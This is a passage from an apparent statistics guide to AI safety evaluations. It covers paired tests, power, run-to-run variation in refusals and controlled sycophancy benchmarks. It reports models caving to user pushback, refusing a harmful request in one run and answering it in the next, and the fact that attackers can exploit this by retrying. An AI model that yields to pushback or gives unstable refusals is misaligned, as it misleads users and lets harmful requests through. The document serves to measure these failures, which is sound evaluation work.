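If the true net change is zero, the variance of the observed net change is *f*/N. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level therefore gives a significant result when the observed change is more than 1.96 × √(*f*/N) from zero. If the true change is *d*, the observed change varies around *d* with the slightly smaller variance (*f* − *d*²)/N. It will exceed the threshold 80% of the time if *d* lies 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. So the test has 80% power when

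*d* = 1.96 × √(*f*/N) + 0.84 × √((*f* − *d*²)/N)

Multiplying by √N, dividing by *d* and squaring gives

N = [1.96√*f* + 0.84√(*f* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

For a 10-point change and a flip rate of 20%, the bracket is 0.877 + 0.366 = 1.243. Its square is 1.546, and dividing by 0.01 gives 154.6, so the test needs 155 items. Zarathu provides the same formula as R code. The table gives the results for other cases.

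| Flip rate | Items for a 5-point change | Items for a 10-point change | Items for a 20-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 77 | impossible |
| 20% | 626 | 155 | 37 |
| 30% | 940 | 234 | 57 |
| 40% | 1,254 | 312 | 77 |

The required number of items is roughly proportional to the flip rate, and it quadruples when the change to be detected is halved. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) explains why the net change alone does not determine the power, which depends on the probability that a flip goes in the favored direction. For a net change of 10 points, this probability is 100% if the flip rate is 10%, 75% if it is 20%, and 62.5% if it is 40%. The closer the probability is to 50%, the more flips are needed to distinguish it from chance.

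The sycophancy test had 50 items and a flip rate of 30%, so solving for *d* gives a minimum detectable change of about 21 points. The model was sycophantic on 40% of items before training, so the test could reliably detect a reduction only if training removed at least about half of the sycophancy. Its power to detect a 10-point reduction was about 25%.

Connor's formula is one of several approximations. According to documentation from the statistics company SAS, Miettinen's method tends to be slightly more accurate but sometimes gives too few items. For a 10-point change it gives 56, 148 and 309 items at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, so the two methods differ noticeably only when almost all flips go one way. The choice of test also matters in that case. With 77 items, a 10% flip rate and all flips in one direction, the exact test has 79% power and the mid-p test has 89%. Düvel and Kopiez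 (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, compared four methods for a one-sided test and found that they required between 113 and 134 items for a 10-point change and a 20% flip rate. These differences are small compared with the fourfold range in item counts that results from not knowing the flip rate.

### Choosing a flip rate before there are data

A developer can estimate the flip rate by running both conditions on a few items as a pilot, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 15 of 50 items flip, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%, and detecting a 10-point change would take from about 150 to 340 items.

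Running the unchanged model twice is often easier, since the new version doesn't have to exist yet. This measures how many flips come from run-to-run variation alone, and the real comparison will usually have more. Siu and colleagues repeated 15 items five times on two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same outcome all five times on 80% of the items and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 93%. These figures imply that two runs of the same model would differ on about 8% to 12% of items for Sonnet and 3% to 4% for Qwen. An assumed flip rate of 5% would therefore be too low for Sonnet, even with no change to the model or its instructions.

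A developer with no data can plan for a range of flip rates. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits that depend only on the two expected rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The flip rate cannot be lower than the difference between them. Its upper limit is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂, the flip rate if the two outcomes were unrelated. For a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, the limits are 10% and 26%, which require 77 and 202 items. The upper limit assumes that the intervention does not reverse the model's behavior item by item, which could push the flip rate higher.

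Earlier comparisons can narrow the range. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card and colleagues used past results on the GLUE language tasks to predict how much two models' answers would overlap, given the baseline accuracy and the size of the improvement. They then calculated the smallest improvement that each task's test set could detect. Safety evaluators could do the same if more of them published item-level results.

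A blinded sample size review can also correct the planned number of items partway through. Someone counts the flips in the first batch without looking at their direction, then recalculates the number of items using the observed flip rate and the original target change. This doesn't raise the false-alarm risk of an exact test because, if there is no real effect, the number of flips gives no information about their direction. The two overall rates must stay hidden during the review, since their difference would show which direction was more common.

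### Dropping items that never change

Dropping items that are unlikely to flip, as Kübler and colleagues recommend, saves money. Suppose a list has a flip rate of 20% and a net change of 10 points, and half of its items never flip. Removing that half raises the flip rate to 40% and the net change to 20 points. The required number of items falls from 155 to 77, while the number of flips stays the same.

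However, a 20-point change on the selected items is a 10-point change on the original list, so a reader who sees only the first figure will think the effect is twice as large as it is on the original list. The developer can correct this by dividing *b* − *c* by the original number of items, but that assumes the dropped items would not have flipped. In Kübler and colleagues' own test, 14% of the flips were among the dropped questions.

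The assumption is riskier in safety testing. An item may be stable across repeated runs of the same model and still flip under a jailbreak or after new training. The requests a model always refuses include the most blatant ones, and a developer would especially want to know if the model began to answer those. One safeguard is to keep a random sample of the stable items and give each more weight in the analysis to account for those left out.

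### The resolution ratio

Kotawala turns the sample-size calculation into a statistic for finished tests, called the resolution ratio. It is the number of items in the test divided by the number needed to detect, with 80% power, a true change as large as the observed one. The sycophancy test has 50 items and Kotawala's version of the formula requires 112, so the ratio is 0.45. Kotawala calls a difference resolvable if the ratio is at least 1, and uses this standard mainly to audit public leaderboard rankings.

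For a single comparison, the ratio is the p-value in another form, as Kotawala acknowledges. A ratio of 1 means that the estimate is 2.80 standard errors from zero, or a p-value of 0.005. A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives a ratio of 0.49. The standard is therefore a much stricter significance threshold, but it is easier for developers to act on because it tells them how many items they need, which is about twice as many when the p-value is 0.05.

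A calculation that treats the observed change as the true one can suggest a badly wrong number of items. If the sycophancy training really reduces the rate by 10 points, the developer needs 234 items by Connor's formula, twice as many as for the observed 14 points. A new test is better planned around the smallest change that would matter.

### A factor of two

Many sample-size calculators handle only two separate groups. A common shortcut is to multiply the calculator's answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Kotawala warns that this can give half the correct number of items. In an example comparing success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 items, but the shortcut gives 515 if the starting figure is 736. A test with 515 items has only about 51% power.

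The mistake comes from using the variance of one group, when the difference between two groups has about twice that variance. A two-group calculator should already include both variances, so multiplying its answer *per group* by 1 − ρ gives about the right number of items.

Kotawala lists the R package pwr among the tools that return the lower figure, but the package's documentation contradicts this. For a standardized difference of 0.2, its guide gives 392.4 observations per group, which is the two-group figure. The lower figure would be half that, 196. R Documentation's *Power calculation for two proportions (same sample sizes)* also defines the output as the number per sample. In Kotawala's example, this function would return about 1,471, and the shortcut would then give 1,030, almost exactly the right answer.

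The error is still easy to make. The same package's function for comparing one group with a fixed value returns the smaller figure. A user could also halve the correct number per group, reasoning that each item is used in both conditions. Connor's formula avoids the problem because it starts from the flip rate and needs no correlation.

### Power after the fact

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate "observed power", the power their test would have if the true effect equaled the observed one. This adds no information to the p-value. With the usual approximation, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%, and any larger p-value corresponds to less. The sycophancy test, with an asymptotic p-value of 0.071, has an observed power of 44%. A researcher could use low observed power to explain away any non-significant result, even if the treatment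 does nothing. Kotawala cites a 2001 article by Hoenig and Heisey that criticizes this practice.

SudoBench's marking of fragile results has a similar limitation. Siu and colleagues describe the minimum detectable change as "pre-specified," but they calculate it from the observed number of flips, so it depends only on *b* and *c*, as the p-value does. All 127 results that pass have p-values of 0.016 or lower, and the nine that fail have p-values of 0.021 or higher. The marking is useful as a stricter p-value threshold, but it is not separate evidence about the quality of the test.

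Power is informative when it is calculated for a change chosen independently of the observed result. For example, the sycophancy test had a 25% chance of detecting a 10-point reduction, whatever its actual result was.

### Why significant results from small tests are too large

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. Suppose the sycophancy training truly reduces the rate by 10 points, with a flip rate of 30%. In a test with 50 items, only an observed change of more than about 15 points is significant. About a quarter of such tests would reach significance, and their average estimate would be about 20 points, twice the true effect. With 234 items and 80% power, the average significant estimate would be about 11 points.

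This exaggeration, often called the winner's curse, occurs even if every researcher is honest, as long as significant results are more likely to be published or acted on. It inflates small effects much more than large ones. In SudoBench, the gains of 50 or 60 points are far above the threshold and need little correction. The nine fragile results, at 16 to 22 points, are the most likely to shrink if someone repeats the experiment.

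### Adding items until the result is significant

Writing 50 more prompts after seeing a p-value of 0.077, then testing again, raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the training did nothing and the first 11-to-4 split was luck. If the new items produce about as many flips as the first 50, the combined result still has a 17% chance of being significant in the hoped-for direction, because it includes the lucky first batch. A developer who plans to test after each of five equal batches, and to stop at the first p-value below 0.05, has a false-alarm risk of about 14%. With ten batches the risk is about 19%, and with unlimited batches a false alarm is eventually certain.

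The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% between them. With two looks, testing each at a threshold of 0.025 keeps the total risk below 5%.

A sequential test lets the developer check the results after every item. Kotawala uses one that works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the direction of each flip. If flips are equally likely to go either way, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop and declare a change as soon as the total reaches 20 dollars, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% however often they check. To avoid guessing how lopsided the flips will be, the gambler spreads the dollar evenly over many possible probabilities of a flip going one way, from 1% to 99%.

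This freedom requires stronger evidence. If all flips go the same way, the gambler's total passes $20 at the eighth flip, whereas the exact test needs only six. The 11 to 4 split in the sycophancy test leaves the gambler with about $1.50. Even a 14 to 4 split, which has an exact p-value of 0.031, leaves only about $4.50.

In Kotawala's simulations, the sequential test had false-alarm rates of 3.5% and 4.3%. On average, it needed 1.8 to 2.3 times as many items as a fixed-size test with 80% power. This ratio overstates how many extra items the sequential method requires, because the sequential test detected the real difference in 97% to 100% of trials, and a fixed-size test with 97% power would need 1.9 times as many items as one with 80%. The method suits a developer who can keep producing new prompts and wants to stop early if the effect is large. If only 50 prompts are available, a single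 test planned in advance makes better use of them.

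## Refusals that change between identical runs

An unchanged model can refuse a harmful request in one run and answer it in the next. SudoBench's check for such flips covered only 15 items. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) also checked for them, running 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four language models.

Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, all small models that anyone can download. The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with no jailbreaks added. Larsen used four temperatures and five random seeds at each. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding) the model always picks the most probable next word, and at 1.0 it draws words according to its own probabilities.

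Another language model, acting as judge, labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. A prompt's stability index is the share of its responses that carry its most common label, so 16 refusals out of 20 give an index of 0.8. Larsen also counts the prompts whose label changed at least once, which over all 20 runs was 18% of prompts for Gemma and 28% for Qwen 3. This count can only grow as runs are added, so these figures are not flip rates between two runs. The table shows both measures for five runs at one temperature.

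| Model | Label changed, temperature 0 | Label changed, temperature 1.0 | Mean index, temperature 0 | Mean index, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.986 | 0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.985 | 0.926 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.967 | 0.945 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.972 | 0.932 |

### How far to trust a single run

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single runs with the majority label of all five runs at the same temperature. A single run agreed with the majority on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using the majority of three runs raised agreement at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. These percentages are slightly high because each run counts toward the majority it is compared with. If every label were a coin toss, a single run would still agree with its five-run majority 69% of the time.

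The refusal rate from a single run is right on average, because some responses are worse than the model's usual response to that prompt and others are better. An agreement of 90.3% therefore does not mean that the rate is off by ten points. Comparing two single runs is a greater problem, since either can depart from the majority. The agreement figures imply that two runs of the unchanged Llama model would get different labels on 13% to 19% of prompts at temperature 1.0, and on 2% to 3% at temperature 0. A developer planning a before-and-after test can use these figures as a minimum flip rate for a model of this kind.

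The figures depend on the judge. Larsen used Llama 3.1 70B for the single-run comparison and Claude 3.5 Haiku for the table. Of about 35,000 responses that both judges labeled, Claude labeled 2,915 as full answers and Llama labeled 1,955. The Claude judge also sometimes gave identical responses different labels. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response in all five runs at temperature 0 for 154 prompts, and nine of these received mixed labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, only one of 643 such prompts did. Many of the label changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average share of prompts that changed label over 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%.

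All four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the models that leading companies deploy, and Larsen notes that larger ones may behave differently. Stability also varied by topic, with requests for copyrighted text by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable. A list with many borderline requests will therefore be noisier than one made up of blatant ones.

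### The flip rate of an unchanged model

Suppose a model refuses an item with probability *p* in every run, independently of other runs. It refuses in the first run and answers in the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse order is equally likely, so the two runs differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.3, an unchanged model gives different results in the two runs 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. This falls to 18% when *p* is 0.9 and about 2% when *p* is 0.99.

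Between identical runs, an item is as likely to flip from refusal to answer as from answer to refusal, which is the null hypothesis of McNemar's test. Run-to-run variation therefore doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it makes real changes harder to detect. If training lowers an item's refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.7, one run before training and one after will show a flip toward answering with probability 0.27 and a flip toward refusing with probability 0.07, for a total flip rate of 34% when the true change is 20 percentage points.

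Because a model may refuse a request in one run and answer it in an identical one, a developer who wants to show examples of requests that the new model has stopped refusing should first rerun them on both versions. Hardware and serving changes can also change whether a model refuses. An attacker can exploit an unstable refusal by trying again.

### Analyzing several runs per item

In another invented example, a developer runs each of 20 harmful requests five times before training and five times after. The model refuses in 90 of the 100 runs before training and 78 of the 100 after. The number of refusals stays the same for 11 requests, falls for six (by 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1) and rises for three (by 1, 1 and 2).

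The developer should first average the five runs of each request under each condition, then subtract one average from the other. This leaves 20 differences, one per item, with a mean of 12 percentage points. There are several ways to test whether that mean differs from zero:

| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Paired t-test on the 20 differences | 0.13 |
| Permutation test on the 20 differences | 0.18 |
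| Signed-rank test on the 20 differences | 0.19 |
| Two-group z-test on 100 and 100 responses (wrong) | 0.02 |

The t-test divides the mean by its standard error of 7.6 points, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √20. It then compares the result, 1.58, with a bell curve that has slightly heavier tails to allow for the small number of items.

The permutation test uses the fact that, if training had no effect, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The nine nonzero differences have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of signs, and 90 of these give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 90/512. With larger sets, a computer tries a few thousand random combinations instead of all of them.

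The signed-rank test works the same way but replaces the size of each difference with its rank, so a few extreme items, such as a request that went from five refusals to none, have less influence. However, the test no longer measures the net change, so the permutation test usually fits the question better. With a single run per condition, all nonzero differences have the same size, so both tests become the exact version of McNemar's test.

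The last row of the table counts every response as a separate item. This gives a standard error of 5.2 points and makes the fall look significant, but most of the fall comes from three requests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, a term from the ecologist Hurlbert. The pooled standard error is too small for a claim about requests in general, but too large for a claim about just these 20, where only run-to-run variation counts. The standard error for that narrower claim is about 3.2 points, so the fall on this list is fairly certain. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling caused both errors on programming problems.

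### More runs or more items

Let ω² be the variance across items of the true change, and let σ₁² and σ₂² be the average run-to-run variances before and after. With K runs of each of N items under each condition,

variance of the net change = [ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K] / N

For an item that the model refuses with probability *p*, the run-to-run variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the model has hardly changed, σ₁² + σ₂² is therefore the flip rate between two identical runs. Suppose the flip rate is 16%, near the middle of the range for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, and the effect of training varies across items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so ω² is 0.04. The table gives the minimum detectable change with 80% power.

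| Items | Runs per condition | Total responses | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 12.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 6.6 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.6 points |

For a fixed number of responses, using more prompts is never worse than running each prompt more times. A developer with 500 suitable prompts does as well running each one once as running 100 of them an unlimited number of times. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, collecting one answer to each of 1,980 questions would lower it to 4.2 points with the same number of answers.

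New items are rarely free, though. An expert may need an hour to write a realistic request about dangerous biology and check the scoring rule, whereas rerunning it costs a few cents. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs for single scores when each new problem has a price. The same reasoning for a paired comparison gives

best K = √[*r*(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2ω²)]

where *r* is the cost of a new item divided by the cost of one response. With the variances above, an item that costs as much as two responses justifies two runs per condition, and one that costs as much as 50 justifies ten.

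Running each item three times is common, but it can waste money. In simulations for one test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that this approach gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned allocation. The plan used all the available items first, because items accounted for about 80% of the variance, and then varied the prompt wording.

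The number of runs can also differ between items. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes software that stops repeating an item once the estimate for that item is precise enough. For a test with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, this removed 57% to 97% of the runs across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. The software samples more cautiously when a success rate is near zero, which matters in safety tests for rare harmful answers. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreements between runs of the same task to narrow the confidence interval. On a programming benchmark with a budget of 1,100 responses per model configuration, the median interval was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling.

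### How large is run-to-run variation?

Wang measured both parts of the variance for many pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from run-to-run variation. For two versions of a programming model with the same starting point, it was about a sixth of the run-to-run standard error.

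Wang's set of 164 programming problems, HumanEval, shows how the gains from pairing and averaging combine for models that solve about half of the problems.

| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

These are the smallest *observed* differences with a p-value below 0.05. The minimum detectable changes, at 80% power, would be about 40% larger. HumanEval is also a capability test, and refusals could vary differently. A model may refuse most blatant requests every time, so averaging over repeated runs would remove little variation, while new training may affect some kinds of request much more than others. Developers can check this by running a pilot on both versions of the model.

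Estimating ω² directly from the spread of the item averages gives too large a value, because with five runs per item those averages differ somewhat by chance even if the model has not changed. Subtracting the estimated run-to-run variance divided by K corrects this. In one of Wang's checks with five answers per question, skipping this step made the estimate wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. The correction is only for splitting the variance into its parts. The paired t-test uses the uncorrected spread, because both item-to-item and run-to-run variation affect the observed mean.

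### Lowering the temperature

Larsen's results suggest that running the test at temperature 0 is an easier way to get stable scores. Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical deployments and considers one run per prompt sufficient under greedy decoding. Miller, however, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance.

A model that refuses a request with probability 0.7 at temperature 1.0 might refuse it every time at temperature 0, and the test would miss the 30% of users who get an answer. Miller also shows that lowering the temperature may only move the variance from repeated runs to differences between questions. If a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0 each probability becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions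 triples to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce. Wang saw something similar on a test of reasoning about computer code, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but the choice of questions accounted for most of it at 0.2.

Larsen's advice is sound for a company that will also deploy the model at temperature 0. If users will get responses at temperature 1.0, the company should test at 1.0, even though that takes more runs or items.

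### Prompts from shared templates

Repeated runs are one case of a wider problem, in which a test contains groups of related results. Developers often produce hundreds of prompts by inserting different requests into a few templates, such as "You are an actor playing a chemist." If training changes how the model responds to that template, its responses to many of the prompts may change together.

The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance. For groups of *m* items it is

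design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two items from the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows how quickly it grows. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. A list of 500 prompts from 20 templates would then carry about as much information as 147 unrelated prompts.

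In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the *changes* in two items, which may be much lower than the correlation between their scores. If a template makes every request easier to refuse both before and after training, its effect cancels. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, initially treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. It later measured a correlation of 0.171 within prompts, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. Its original confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. But the difference between model generations remained overwhelming in a prompt-by-prompt test, since each prompt served as its own comparison.

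The safest analysis averages the changes within each template and treats those averages as the data. A t-test on 20 templates then uses 20 numbers, and a permutation test reverses the signs of template averages. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors is an alternative, but such formulas tend to underestimate the standard error with fewer than about 50 groups. *GYROval* reports a false-alarm rate of 8% to 12%, instead of the intended 5%, for 11 to 20 groups.

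Evaluators also have to decide which prompts and responses to group together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that pick up harmful behavior from narrow training, groups each prompt with all its paraphrases and all the responses to them. In one set of measurements, this reduced 195 prompt identifiers to 75 groups.

When a judge scores the same response repeatedly, its scores are especially highly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For a correlation of ρ, the effective number of ratings can never exceed 1/ρ, however often the judge runs. Repeated scoring shows how inconsistent the judge is but does little to correct an error it makes every time.

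### The Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's 2023 announcement *Claude 2* reported that the model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal test. Kaur examines a related result from the model card, which describes the model's tests and limits. On 328 harmful prompts, Claude 2 gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0, or 1,640 in all.

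Four of the 328 prompts were flagged, a rate of 1.2%, and Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. It would mix two units to divide the four prompts by the 1,640 responses, which gives 0.24%. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been between four and 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more for deployment, but Anthropic did not publish the number of bad responses needed to calculate it.

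The precision of a rate per response would also depend on the correlation between responses to the same prompt:

| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,640 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 547 |
| 1 | 5 | 328 |

The true correlation is unknown but was probably well above zero. Kaur writes that, according to the model card, about half the sampled responses to one of the flagged prompts were bad, which would be very unlikely if bad responses were scattered at random over all 1,640.

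Neither document gives the number of flips between Claude 1.3 and Claude 2. Suppose the claimed twofold improvement referred to these 328 prompts and meant that the number of flagged prompts fell from eight to four. At best, the remaining four were all among the original eight, so four prompts improved and none got worse, which would give an exact p-value of 0.125. If the two sets of flagged prompts did not overlap, eight would have improved and four worsened, with a p-value of 0.39. Sampling five responses per prompt could have made the comparison more sensitive, but only if Anthropic had compared the share of bad responses for each prompt instead of counting flagged prompts.

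## Sycophancy tests with and without user pushback

The 50-item example compared sycophancy before and after training, but evaluators more often look for it within a single conversation. The model answers a question, the user objects without giving new evidence, and the model answers again. A changed answer is called a pushback flip, and the usual score is the share of answers that flip.

Many evaluators count only answers that were correct at first. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions with 1.2 million trials, keeps a two-turn conversation only if the model's first answer was right. This filter makes sense because a change from wrong to right may be what the user needs. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures "unsupported-yielding" on initially correct answers when the user offers no new information, and "rational-updating" on initially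 wrong answers when the user supplies evidence. However, keeping only initially correct answers rules out the most obvious significance test.

### Changes that can go only one way

McNemar's test assumes that, if behavior has not changed, flips in the two directions are equally likely. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical AI agents, gives the exact condition: for each item, both answers must have the same probability of a given outcome. Selecting items by their first answer breaks this condition. For example, if every first answer is correct, answers can only flip from right to wrong.

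Suppose a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time, and its second answer does not depend on its first or on anything the user says. Across all items, 16% go from right to wrong and 16% from wrong to right. If the test keeps only the items the model first answered correctly, 20% of them go from right to wrong and none can go the other way. With 40 such items, about eight answers change, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.008 even though the user's objection had no effect.

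Keeping all the items makes the test usable again, but it then measures only the net change in accuracy, so corrected answers can cancel out abandoned correct ones. *Instability Floors* shows this in simulations, where McNemar's test hardly ever detected effects that went in opposite directions on different items.

### The matched control

A better comparison uses a matched control, which is a rerun identical to the test condition except that it lacks the feature under study. To control for pushback, the evaluator replays the same question and first answer, then, without objecting, asks the model to answer again.

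In an invented example, a model initially answers 40 questions correctly. It changes eight of those answers after pushback and five after a neutral request to answer again. Two of the answers change in both arms.

| | Changes after neutral request | Keeps answer after neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes after pushback** | 2 | 6 (*b*) |
| **Keeps answer after pushback** | 3 (*c*) | 29 |

An evaluator who tested the eight pushback flips against an even split would again get a p-value of 0.008 and report strong evidence of sycophancy. The same test on the five changes after the neutral request gives a p-value of 0.063, so the evaluator would come close to reporting sycophancy even though no user objected.

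The valid test compares the pushback arm with the neutral arm. The answers to six items changed only after pushback, and the answers to three changed only after the neutral request, which gives an exact p-value of 0.51 and a mid-p value of 0.34. The share of changed answers was 7.5 points higher with pushback, with a Bonett-Price interval from −8.2 to 22.5 points. The filter does not bias this comparison, because both arms start from the same first answers.

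The data do not show that the model resists pushback, either. Detecting a true difference of 7.5 points with 80% power would take about 310 initially correct items, assuming answers flip between the arms at the same rate. A model that gets 60% of questions right would need to answer about 520 questions to produce that many.

### SycoLens

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) applied a matched control on a large scale. Its test, SycoLens, was published in October 2026 and covers eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with about 760,000 replayed conversations. The main set has 240 short first-person stories, and the model judges whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang measure only whether the model changes its verdict, and do not treat either verdict as true.

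Each replay contains the question, the model's earlier answer, one line from the user and a request for a final answer. The control omits the user's line but is otherwise identical. For each item, Huang and Zhang subtract the share of changed answers in the control from the share in replays with the user's line, then average these differences over all items. They compute intervals by resampling items, so repeated replays of one item do not count as separate items.

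They also reviewed 14 earlier sycophancy tests. None had a full control of this kind, but seven had a partial one, such as a prompt without the user's opinion. One of the tests with no control was a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models in that experiment changed 46% of their answers on average after being challenged. Without a control, readers cannot tell how many of those answers would have changed without the challenge.

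Models can change many of their answers even without pushback. SycoLens includes a second set of items, in which the model tracks two counters through a simple program and says whether the result is above or below a threshold. On the longest programs Huang and Zhang gave Claude Haiku 4.5, it changed 26% of its answers when the user had said nothing. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% at their own longest settings. Comparing raw pushback flip rates would therefore attribute up to 26 percentage points of ordinary instability to sycophancy in Haiku 4.5, but at most 1.1 points in the other three models.

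Those three models were not especially sure of their answers. If they had answered again from scratch, they would have contradicted themselves 27% to 41% of the time. Seeing their own earlier answer in the conversation made them stick to it, so the control has to contain the same earlier answer rather than ask the question afresh.

A matched control does not correct for first answers that the model rarely gives. Huang and Zhang replayed answers that a model had given in only a minority of its attempts. In nine of ten models, an opposing opinion raised the share of changed answers by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points over the control, and the exact wording made little difference. They conclude that a flip rate on such answers mostly measures a return to the model's usual view. A set of initially correct answers will include some that the model got right by luck, and an evaluator can find them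 only by first asking each question several times.

#### Two kinds of pushback

Each user line in SycoLens is either an opinion or a dispute. An opinion states the opposite verdict, for example "I'm certain this was wrong." A dispute challenges the answer without naming another, as in "Are you sure?" Both imply the same alternative because only two verdicts are possible, but the models reacted to them very differently. The table shows how much each line raised the share of changed verdicts on the moral stories, in percentage points over the control.

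| Model | "I'm fairly confident" the opposite is true | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Huang and Zhang ranked ten of the models under each line and calculated the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.82 among rankings under the three opinion lines and 0.88 among those under the three polite disputes. Rankings under an opinion line and rankings under a dispute had an average correlation of −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.21.

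That interval covers uncertainty about the items but not about the models. Ten models are few for a correlation, and another ten might show some agreement between the two kinds of pushback. The difference is less likely to be an accident of the items or the wording, because it reappeared with 80 new stories and a paraphrase of every line. This replication matters because Huang and Zhang chose their nine main tests after a first look at the data.

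Research on the internals of smaller models points to the same conclusion. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) searched three open models for the attention heads (small components that move information between words) that lead a model to give in. They found one group that carries the user's stated opinion and a separate group that suppresses the model's original answer after a bare "Are you sure?"

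The answer format also affects the ranking. When the model had to reply yes or no, the correlation between the two families rose to 0.65. Part of this rise comes from a shift toward the word "no" under pressure, which Huang and Zhang detected by asking both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. When they used only the version in which a changed verdict meant saying "yes", the correlation was 0.34. An evaluator who asks only one version of a yes-or-no question cannot distinguish this shift from sycophancy.

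#### Items near a model's own boundary

Before applying any pressure, Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict on each story 21 times. On most stories, all 21 verdicts agreed. They describe a story as near the model's boundary if at least four of the 21 verdicts differed from the majority. The effect of an opposing opinion was 39.7 points larger on these stories than on the unanimous ones, and the effect of a dispute was 36.5 points larger.

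Claude Sonnet 5's overall effect was 25.5 points, but the effect was 91.7 points on the ten stories near its boundary and 17.5 points on those where it had always given the same verdict. The interval for the ten stories runs from 78.3 to 100 points. It is a percentile bootstrap interval, which is often too narrow with so few items, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. Stories with firm answers still contribute about half of the overall effect in the three models that opinions moved most, where they make up 175 to 223 of the 240 stories.

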